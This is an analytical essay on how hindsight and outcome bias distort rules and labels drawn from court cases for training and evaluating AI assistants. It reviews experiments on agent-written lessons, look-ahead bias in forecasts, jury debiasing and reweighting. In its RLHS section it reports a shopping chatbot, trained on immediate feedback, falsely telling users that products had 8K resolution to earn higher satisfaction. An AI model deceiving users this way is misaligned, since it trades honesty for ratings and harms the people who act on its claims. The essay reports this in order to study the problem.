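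The instruction made a measurable difference in two cases. Without it, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher, and Gemini's at the high setting were 0.9 points higher. Since warnings seem not to help people, this gives some hope that models are easier to correct. But asking Gemini at the high setting for five weighted estimates instead of one raised the measured shift by 4.5 points, so a developer who changed only the answer format could mistake its effect for a change in the bias.

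A shift of a few percentage points would matter far more in the bank's case, where adding 3.9 points to the 0.2% risk would raise the expected loss from $1 to about $20. Everyday stories can't show whether the shift would be that large for such a rare event. An instruction to ignore the outcome also wouldn't restore facts that a judge left out, or remove clues like those Zhu and colleagues found in medical texts written after the diagnosis.

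*Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura and colleagues, 2026) compared models' judgments of clinical timelines. According to Jhang, it found shifts consistent with hindsight when the models were given the outcome. Such timelines are closer than the everyday stories to the long record of events in a court case, so this finding is a reason not to generalise from those stories.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a way to detect when a model bases a decision on evidence that arrived later. Each piece of evidence in the record has a random four-character code. The model has the complete record but decides as of an earlier time. If it cites the code of a test result that had not yet arrived, it has used later evidence. Counting these citations gives a lower bound on how often this happens, because a model can use later evidence without citing it. Developers could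 code the facts in a case file the same way if they knew when the defendant learned each one.

### From one failure to a rule

In the experiments above, models were asked for a judgment, whereas a developer who wants a specification asks for a rule. The closest test of moving from judgments to rules comes from work on AI agents, some of which write short lessons after a task and read them before the next one. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether such a lesson can present bad luck as a bad decision.

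The study used 256 invented settings, each with a recurring task, such as exporting sales records, and a choice of two tools. A log showed how reliable each tool had been. In one sample setting, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. The previous run had used the better tool and failed because of a temporary error. That failure should hardly matter, since it lowers the tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%.

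A model read an account of a failed run and wrote a lesson from it. A new session of the same model then received the log, the previous run's result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. The new session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases on average across 11 models. The rate was 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, and also 0.4% when the model had written the lesson from a successful run.

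The instruction for writing lessons came from ReasoningBank, a published system with separate instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the instruction is to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which implies that something was wrong with the decision. Nakayashiki tried two changes. The first was to add a note to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The second was to use the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, with an invitation to say if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool in the next run after the chance failure.

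| Model | Irrelevant note | Lesson from the failure | Lesson, with added note | Lesson, with neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
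| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

The neutral instruction did better on average, but it changed two things, so the study can't show which one helped. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. A developer would have to test the particular model that writes the rules, and should be wary of prompts such as "What should the bank have done differently?", which also assume a mistake.

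Reading the lessons for obvious errors might not be enough. Claude Opus 5.5's lessons named the worse tool in 67% of cases, more than any other model's, but never led it to choose that tool. In one lesson, it wrote, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Grok 4.7's lessons never named the worse tool, but Grok chose it in 10.5% of the next runs.

For example, a lesson written by Qwen 3.8 Max advised switching to the other backup tool if the first one failed *during* a run. The new session used this advice to choose its first tool for the next run, before anything had failed. A rule drawn from a case can lose its conditions in the same way. A duty to tell customers about an exception if they ask could become a duty to tell everyone.

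The models made fewer mistakes when the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. With that statement, the lesson raised the rate of worse choices by about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 without it. A model that hadn't seen the statement might reasonably suspect that the better tool had broken, so not every switch was a clear error. The smaller effect fits loosely with Kelman and colleagues' finding that people who are sure of the earlier probability resist the bias.

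Good luck had almost no effect. When the previous run had used the worse tool and succeeded, models chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. This asymmetry is a problem for rules derived from cases, because most rulings follow bad outcomes, and those are the outcomes after which the models in this study went wrong.

The models chose between two tools and did not judge anyone's honesty, so the study's task differs greatly from applying deception law. They also read a single lesson once, whereas a developer would combine many rulings. The same model wrote and read each lesson, so the differences in the table could come from the writing or the reading. No control repeated the fact of the failure without giving advice, so the reminder alone may have caused part of the effect. Nakayashiki also did not test whether the altered instructions stop a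 model from learning when a failure does reveal a fault. That would matter if the bank's exception began to affect 6 customers in 1,000.

There are still reasons to take the result seriously. Nakayashiki published the plan before collecting the data and used a fixed rule, not an LLM judge, to score the choices. But language models did most of the work on the paper, including its design and drafting, and no outside person had reviewed it, so someone else should repeat the study before anyone relies on the exact percentages. The models tested also had the complete log, which should have made the error easy to avoid. Someone who draws a rule from the ruling against the bank has no log of the 998 customers who lost nothing, and the study did not test that harder case.

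### Outcomes the model remembers

Most evidence on remembered outcomes comes from finance, where researchers test whether models can predict share prices from old news. A model may do well because it remembers what happened next, a problem known as *look-ahead bias*. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give the example of Kodak, which announced a $765 million government loan on 28 July 2020. Its shares rose by about 318% the next day. When the researchers gave Llama 3.3 only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down, the model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99%, which it could not have worked out from the question.

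They use such questions to measure how strongly a model seems to recall an outcome. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and its *Lookahead Propensity* is

LAP = *P*(up) + *P*(down).

A value near 1 means the model gives a definite answer, and a value near 0 means it answers that it does not know. The model's training data ends in December 2023, and the average fell almost to zero for dates just after that, as expected if the measure reflects memory.

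A model can recall an outcome without using it in a forecast. To test for that, Gao and colleagues give the model the original headline, ask for a forecast, and fit the equation

return = *a* + *b* × forecast + *c* × LAP + *d* × (forecast × LAP).

If *d* is positive, forecasts are more accurate where the model recalls more, which suggests that memory is helping. In the paper's data, a forecast one step more positive was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP raised that difference by 0.067 points, or about a third.

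This extra accuracy disappeared for dates after the training data ended. That supports the explanation, but less strongly than it seems to, because LAP is close to zero for all those dates, so there is little variation to test. Heavily covered events may also have had clearer headlines, which would make them easier to forecast without any memory of them.

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, avoids some of this difficulty by changing the date while keeping the economic data fixed. Fifteen models read monthly summaries of the American economy and produced market forecasts. Jia then compared how often they predicted falls in crisis months, such as those of late 2008, and in calm years, such as 2013. Each summary had four versions:

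- **Revealed.** The model sees the data, the date and other details that help identify the period.
- **Date only.** The model sees the data and the date without those details.
- **Masked.** The model sees only the data.
- **Wrong date.** The model sees the data with a false date, 66 months away.

If adding the date to masked data makes a model more pessimistic about crisis months, the date has probably triggered knowledge of what followed. Adding a false date is a more striking test, because a model that relies on memory will predict a crash whenever the data are labeled 2008, while one that reasons from the data should ignore the label. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between forecasts for crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted them by the false dates than by the true ones.

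Jia found both effects in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025. None of the three 2024 models for which the date effect could be measured showed either effect. Model size did not explain the difference, and Jia could not establish what did. The effects also depended on technical settings. In one version of Qwen3.6, adding the date widened the gap by 19.3 points, but running the model at higher numerical precision reduced this to 5.6. Test results for an LLM judge may therefore not hold when another provider runs the same model.

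### Why removing names may not be enough

Deleting the names and dates before a model reads a case is only a partial precaution. Jia writes that masking "removes the trigger, not the knowledge", and other details can also trigger that knowledge. In GPT-5.4-mini, the date and the other identifying details together widened the gap between crisis and calm by 33.8 points. The other details accounted for 57% of that increase, so deleting only the dates would have left more than half of the effect in place.

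Court cases are full of identifying details. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is recognizable even without the names, because few other cases involve an airline chatbot that gave a grieving customer the wrong rule on refunds. A developer could blur the facts further, but the case is useful because of the wording of the chatbot's answer and of the policy it contradicted.

Masking is also hard to check, because whether a model can identify a case, whether it remembers the result and whether the memory affects its judgment are separate questions. A developer who asks the model to identify a masked case can't assume the case is safe if the model fails. Qwen3.6 could name the right year for only 9% of the masked summaries, but the date still had a clear effect on its answers. Adding the date did not change Llama 3.1's forecasts, even though the model seemed to recall many market outcomes.

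Instructions seem to work less well on remembered outcomes than they did on the stated outcomes in Jhang's everyday stories. Gao and colleagues cite work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who found that neither masking nor telling models to respect a historical cut-off prevented recall. Jia cites another study in which models instructed to ignore later knowledge still performed very differently from models without it. A model can identify the sentence that states an outcome and set it aside, but its memory of a famous case may be spread across everything it has learned about the company and its industry.

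Cases decided after a model's training ended are safer, because its training data can't include the rulings. But the harm often becomes public long before the ruling. If a large company collapses and a court rules on its statements two years later, the training data of a model trained in between will include the collapse but not the verdict.

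## Ways to remove hindsight from case-derived rules and data

A judge in the suit against the bank has to know that the customer lost $500, because the suit is about the loss, but the people who label the assistant's answer for a dataset (*annotators*) don't. A developer can therefore easily use some remedies that are impractical in a courtroom, although most of the evidence for them comes from mock trials.

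### Withholding the outcome

The simplest remedy is to hide the outcome from the annotators. Courts can only approximate this by splitting a trial into stages (*bifurcation*). The jury first decides whether the defendant is liable, and hears about the injuries only if it says yes. Greene (2009), in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, reports that mock jurors used the severity of an injury to decide liability, although in law it matters only to damages. Experts can make the same mistake. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* describes a study in which anaesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases with bad results. Their judgments that the care was appropriate fell by 31% when they read that the injury was permanent rather than temporary.

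Smith and Greene (2005) found that defendants were more likely to win in split trials, according to an article by Matt Groebe in The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants. They concluded that splitting makes hindsight bias impossible because it removes the information that causes the bias. A grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, seems to describe the plan for this research. The plan was to test splitting alongside an instruction to judge on the evidence and a requirement to give reasons before a verdict.

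Groebe objected that jurors in a split trial still know something went wrong, because otherwise there would be no trial. He therefore used a version of the Duluth flood story to compare a split trial with an ordinary one and with a decision made in advance. Of the students who read the ordinary trial, which described all the damage, 95% found the city liable, compared with 54% in the split trial. Of those who acted as council members before any flood, 41% wanted to require a bridge operator.

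Splitting removed 41 of the 54 percentage points between the ordinary trial and the advance decision. Groebe concluded that it had eliminated the bias because the remaining difference, between 54% and 41%, was not statistically significant, but a non-significant result can't show that the difference was due to chance. The groups' estimates of the probability of a flood did not differ significantly either, so the effect looks more like outcome bias than hindsight bias.

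In a second experiment, all the mock jurors read the split trial. Some first read about a flood that did little damage and wrote down the most likely damage to the bakery. Others first read about severe floods in Nashville and wrote down the worst possible damage. Of the first group, 52% found the city liable, compared with 76% of the second. Jurors who don't know how bad the harm was may therefore imagine it, and their verdict depends partly on what they imagine. A developer can do better than a court by mixing the bank's answer with ordinary ones, so that annotators have no reason to think anyone lost money.

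Splitting the decisions on liability and compensation may not fully separate them. *The Impact of Jury Instructions on the Fusion of Liability and Compensatory Damages* (Wissler, Rector and Saks, 2001) examined the opposite error, in which a defendant's bad conduct affects the compensation. Special instructions reduced this error, but splitting the decisions did not. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* cites another mock-trial experiment, in which plaintiffs won less often in split trials but received more when they won. A developer who uses damages to measure harm should therefore not pool awards from split and ordinary trials.

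Annotators who don't know the outcome can still be wrong about the risk. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (1999) points out that researchers had not tested whether estimates made before or after an event were more accurate, and that people may underestimate risks beforehand. An annotator who knows nothing about banking might put the risk of the $500 loss at zero or at 5%. The developer should tell annotators that the risk is 2 in 1,000 and ask whether the omission was reasonable given that risk.

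### Asking for reasons and giving warnings

Annotators who already know a case's outcome, as they might with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, can try to explain how it could have turned out differently. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988) gave a case history to 194 neuropsychologists. Some estimated the probability of three possible diagnoses, while others first learned that one of the three was correct. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) lists this experiment among several, starting in 1977, that reduced the bias by having people explain how other outcomes could have happened. Roese and Vohs also report that considering other causal explanations can reduce it. This fits Oeberst and Goeckenjan's view that the bias comes from explaining the known outcome.

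Results in legal settings are mixed. Conklin reports that the method made no difference to practising state judges, but that mock jurors who ranked the likelihood of alternative outcomes showed less bias. Kamin and Rachlinski asked students to think of alternatives without requiring them to produce any, and the instruction did not work. Conklin considers written exercises impractical for juries, but a developer can easily add a compulsory question to a form. Before annotators rate the bank's answer, the form could require them to write down why a typical customer would never meet the exception.

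Lawyers can also make the case for other outcomes. Stallard and Worthington (1998), in *Reducing the Hindsight Bias Utilizing Attorney Closing Arguments*, showed mock jurors one of three videotaped versions of the closing arguments in a commercial case. One version left the outcome unknown, one included it, and one included it with a defence argument designed to counter hindsight. The added argument reduced the bias. Pitera (2006), who runs a jury research company, describes mock trials in which a similar strategy led to fewer findings of negligence, and she may be describing the same research. The defence offered a plausible alternative to what happened, pointed out information that became available only later, repeatedly asked jurors to focus on the time before the harm, and warned them against judging in hindsight. Because the defence did all four together, it is unclear which worked.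 Fewer findings of negligence are also not necessarily more accurate, so a developer who copies the strategy needs a comparison group that doesn't know the outcome.

Conklin proposes a simpler method, warning jurors about hindsight bias before they hear the facts. He recruited 132 people online, and each read about either a political rally followed by two killings or a prank that gave an elderly man a heart attack. Half first read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened, along with an instruction to read the facts like someone who does not know the outcome. Those who read the warning put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for those who did not. The difference was statistically significant overall, though the evidence was weaker for the rally (*p* = 0.073) than for the prank (*p* = 0.018).

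Conklin attributes this success to the timing of the warning, but he did not test the same warning placed after the facts. His review includes a detailed warning about judging auditors that worked even though mock jurors read it after the case. His experiment also had no group unaware of the injury, so the correct size of the reduction is unknown. If such a group had answered 50%, the warning would have pushed estimates eight points too low. People may have lowered their answers only because the warning said that such answers are usually too high. Lowering every estimate by 14 points would make no sense for a risk of 2 in 1,000.

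Annotators also have to understand the warning. In one study Greene describes, only 25% of jury-eligible adults recognised the civil standard of proof after hearing instructions on the law. A developer can test annotators on the instructions and leave out those who fail.

### Rebuilding the record of one case

These remedies change how people judge a case, but the text may still be full of hindsight. A developer who wants to use the ruling against the bank can reconstruct what the assistant had in front of it:

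1. **Fix the moment.** The relevant moment is when the assistant sent the short answer, because it could not act on anything it learned later.
2. **Collect documents from before that moment.** These include the customer's question, the assistant's instructions and log, the fee schedule then in force, and the bank's figures on the exception up to that day.
3. **Remove later facts.** The $500 charge, the complaint, any later correction to the answer and the court's account of events all go.
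4. **Write matched versions.** One has no ending, one ends with a customer who pays no unexpected fee, and one ends with the $500 loss. Everything else is identical.
5. **Give each version to different annotators.** All of them answer the same questions about what the assistant knew, how likely a loss was, and whether the omission was reasonable.

A fact can exist before anyone discovers it. Suppose that during the lawsuit, the customer's lawyers find a memo, written a month before the answer, which says that the exception affects 2 in 100 customers. The memo belongs in the record even though they found it a year later. The developer should also note who had it, because a memo the assistant had is evidence about what it believed, while one that was only in a staff folder is evidence about whether the bank took reasonable care. In *Moffatt*, the refund policy on Air Canada's website belongs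 in the record, but the airline's later admission about "misleading words" does not.

A record made entirely of genuine early documents can still mislead if someone selected them in hindsight. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured a similar effect in medical diagnosis. When GPT-5.5 requested evidence step by step, it diagnosed 33.1% of 181 cases correctly after three requests. In another condition, it read each completed case, without the diagnosis, and picked the most useful facts. With three of these facts, it diagnosed 73.5% correctly. Some of the step-by-step requests had produced nothing new, but a gap remained when Ling gave the model equal numbers of facts in both conditions (33.1% and 63.0%).

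A lawyer who has read the whole file could likewise pick three early documents about the exception and make the exception look obvious, when the assistant may have had those documents among 200 others. The developer should keep everything the assistant had, in its original order, or have someone who doesn't know about the dispute make the selection. This is feasible with a complete log, but for an old fraud case the only surviving account may be the judge's selection of facts. It would be better to leave such a case out, or to use it only as an example of what courts have said.

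In an invented example, 100 annotators read each version of the bank's case, and all of them are told the 0.2% risk and the costs. Twenty of those who see no ending judge the omission unreasonable, as do 18 of those who read that the customer paid nothing extra and 45 of those who read about the $500 loss. The developer labels the answer reasonable, based on the group that saw no ending. Compared with that group, reading about the loss raised the share of "unreasonable" judgments by 25 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. This gap is outcome bias if the annotators who read about the loss still accept the 0.2% figure, but hindsight bias has contributed if they put the risk higher.

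All three versions can go into the training data with the same label. The developer should add a second set in which the assistant can see from the customer's account that the exception applies to her, but hides it to sell her the account. Every version in that set has the label "deceptive", even the one where she closes the account before paying a fee. A model then can't get the labels right by checking whether the customer lost money.

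Correcting these labels can still make the dataset worse overall. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* warns that the legal system also has features that favour defendants, such as the difficulty of bringing a claim, so removing only the errors that favour plaintiffs could make the overall result less accurate. Similarly, if the developer removes overly harsh labels but leaves undetected lies labelled as honest, the dataset's remaining errors are mostly too lenient.

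### Weights and ordinary conversations

A clean label for one case says nothing about how common such cases are. Developers often correct an unrepresentative dataset by *reweighting*, which makes some examples count more than others in training or testing. The weight for each kind of example is

weight = share in real use / share in the dataset.

A file might contain 100 short answers, of which 80 led to a loss and 20 did not, while in real use 0.2% lead to a loss. To correct the proportions, each example with a loss gets a weight of 0.002/0.8 = 0.0025, and each example without one gets 0.998/0.2 = 4.99. The 20 examples without a loss then have to represent 99.8% of all answers. For many statistical purposes, the weighted file is only as informative as about 20 randomly chosen answers, and even that assumes the 20 resemble the harmless answers that never reached a file.

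If the file contains no harmless answers, the formula divides by zero. Weighting each example to account for how likely it was to be recorded has the same problem. In the bank's 100,000 conversations, one in 200 losses led to a ruling, so a ruling can stand for 200 losses. But a harmless answer could not lead to a ruling, so no ruling can stand for the 99,800 customers who lost nothing. Undiscovered lies are missing for the same reason.

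The bank can fill the first gap by drawing a random sample of its ordinary conversations and checking which of those customers later paid the fee. The sample has to be large. Among 1,000 conversations, the bank would expect two losses, giving a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.7%, which includes the 0.4% at which the fuller answer becomes worthwhile. With 10,000 conversations and 20 losses, the interval is about 0.12% to 0.31%, which is below 0.4% and so supports the short answer.

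To get more examples of rare events, the bank could take all 200 conversations that led to a loss and a random 998 of the others, giving each of the 998 a weight of 100. These weights work because every conversation had a known chance of selection, which is never true of a collection of rulings. Annotators can also read the sample, without seeing the outcomes, to estimate how often the assistant deceives anyone.

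Sampling has limits too. It requires access to private conversations, and a company may not want to share a sample that shows how often its assistant misleads people. It provides little evidence about kinds of deception that the sampled assistant doesn't practise. Annotators will also miss lies that they can't check using the log.

### Rewriting the rules

A rule drawn from a ruling often includes a condition about results, because the court described the results. The developer can replace it with a condition about what the speaker believed, what evidence it had, or what risk that evidence supported.

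| Rule as a reader might first draw it from cases | Rule that depends on the decision-time record |
|---|---|
| "Never give incorrect information" | "Never assert what you believe false, and check the current policy before stating it" |
| "Never make a forecast that fails" | "Forecast only what you believe, and say how confident the evidence makes you" |
| "Never omit a fact that turns out to matter" | "Never omit a fact in order to create a belief you think false" |
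| "Never give an answer that costs the customer money" | "State an exception if its estimated probability times the loss exceeds the cost of stating it" |

The bank's assistant would need several of these rules together. The rule on risk permits the short answer for a typical customer, but the rule on omissions forbids it when the assistant hides the exception to make a sale.

Developers can also use the matched versions to quickly test whether a rule depends on what happens after the answer, by applying the rule to the same answer in the version with a loss and the version without one. Under "Never give an answer that costs the customer money", the short answer complies only in the version without a loss, so the rule depends on something the assistant couldn't know. Under the rewritten rule, the short answer complies in both versions because the estimated risk is the same.

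The developer then checks that, for each record in a varied set, the assistant has at least one useful answer that satisfies all the rules at once. This tests realizability in practice, though a finite set of records can't prove that the rules never conflict. Neither test detects a rule that is merely too strict, such as "Always state this exception", so the developer also has to compare each rule's benefits and drawbacks, using rates from the ordinary sample.

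*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* discusses a similar proposal for courts, Rachlinski's suggestion that they judge defendants by standards that existed before the harm, such as reliable industry customs. The article warns that such reforms would strongly favour defendants. If industry practice became the standard for AI companies, they could defend a missing exception by pointing out that every bank's assistant omitted it. An assistant can also comply with a rule based on estimated risk by estimating every risk too low.

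### When the outcome exposes a lie

Another problem with hiding outcomes is that annotators may reward successful lies, which look like helpful answers until the listener acts on them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ordinary feedback training has this flaw and propose giving evaluators *more* hindsight.

The main experiments used a shopping chatbot. The chatbot had access to a table of features for three products, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, but the user had to ask it about them. After the conversation, the user bought a product or left. In the standard method, a judge compared two conversations immediately. In the new method, called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, the judge first saw a simulated consequence, such as whether the purchase met the user's needs. The language model Llama 3.1 70B played the user and the judge and simulated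 the consequences.

Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction ratings while users' results got worse. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two of three products had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with simulated consequences correctly said that none had it.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. They scored each choice −1 if the product did not meet the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

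| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, so annotators who saw only these conversations would have had little reason to prefer the honest one. This supports the objection to hiding outcomes. The study used small, older models and artificial shopping tasks, so current assistants may not improve by the same amount.

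But the outcome in this experiment mostly revealed information the chatbot already had. The chatbot's table showed that the television lacked 8K resolution, so an annotator with the same table could have caught the lie without knowing what the user bought. The reconstructed record therefore has to include all the information the speaker had, not only the conversation. The customer's $500 loss, by contrast, doesn't show what the bank's assistant knew. Where the speaker's information is missing, as it often is with human speakers, Wittlin's argument applies and the outcome may be the best evidence available.

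Some of the tables listed a feature as "not specified". A chatbot that says so may still get a poor rating if the user buys the product and is disappointed. Liang and colleagues address this by drawing the consequences from a simulator that does not depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by sounding optimistic. Their theory concerns the average over many simulated consequences, and it addresses flattery well. But that average is only as accurate as the simulator's frequencies. If the simulator gives 1% of the bank's customers a loss instead of 0.2%, training will favour the unnecessary warning.

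Comparing pairs of conversations can cause the opposite error, because a preference doesn't include how much is at stake. Suppose 1,000 customers compare the bank's short and fuller answers after learning their own results. The 998 who lost nothing prefer the short answer, and the two who lost money prefer the fuller one. The vote would still be 998 to 2 if each loss were $50,000, an expected loss of $100 per customer. As with liability treated as a price, the training signal has to include the size of the losses.

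### Using outcomes to estimate risk

A developer can learn from an outcome without using it to judge the decisions that came before it. Once the bank knows about a loss in January, that loss is part of the decision-time record for February. The bank can use it to update the risk estimate and then judge February's answers by the new estimate.

If each short answer carries a 0.2% risk of loss, 10,000 of them should lead to about 20 losses. Chance alone would produce 30 or more only about 2% of the time, so a count that high is good reason to investigate. If the count is 60, the best estimate of the risk rises to 0.6%, and the assistant should switch to the fuller answer. The count alone doesn't show that the earlier answers were careless. But if bank staff had already estimated the risk at 0.6% in a March report, the bank has no excuse for the assistant still using 0.2% in June.

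Counts like these also help with the loophole in rules about estimated risk. Suppose the assistant estimates the risks of 20 unrelated exceptions, and large samples later show that all 20 estimates were too low. If each honest estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of all 20 being too low would be about one in a million. This pattern would show that the assistant's estimates were biased, which no single customer's loss could show. The bank would then have to find out whether bad data or an incentive to keep answers short caused the bias.
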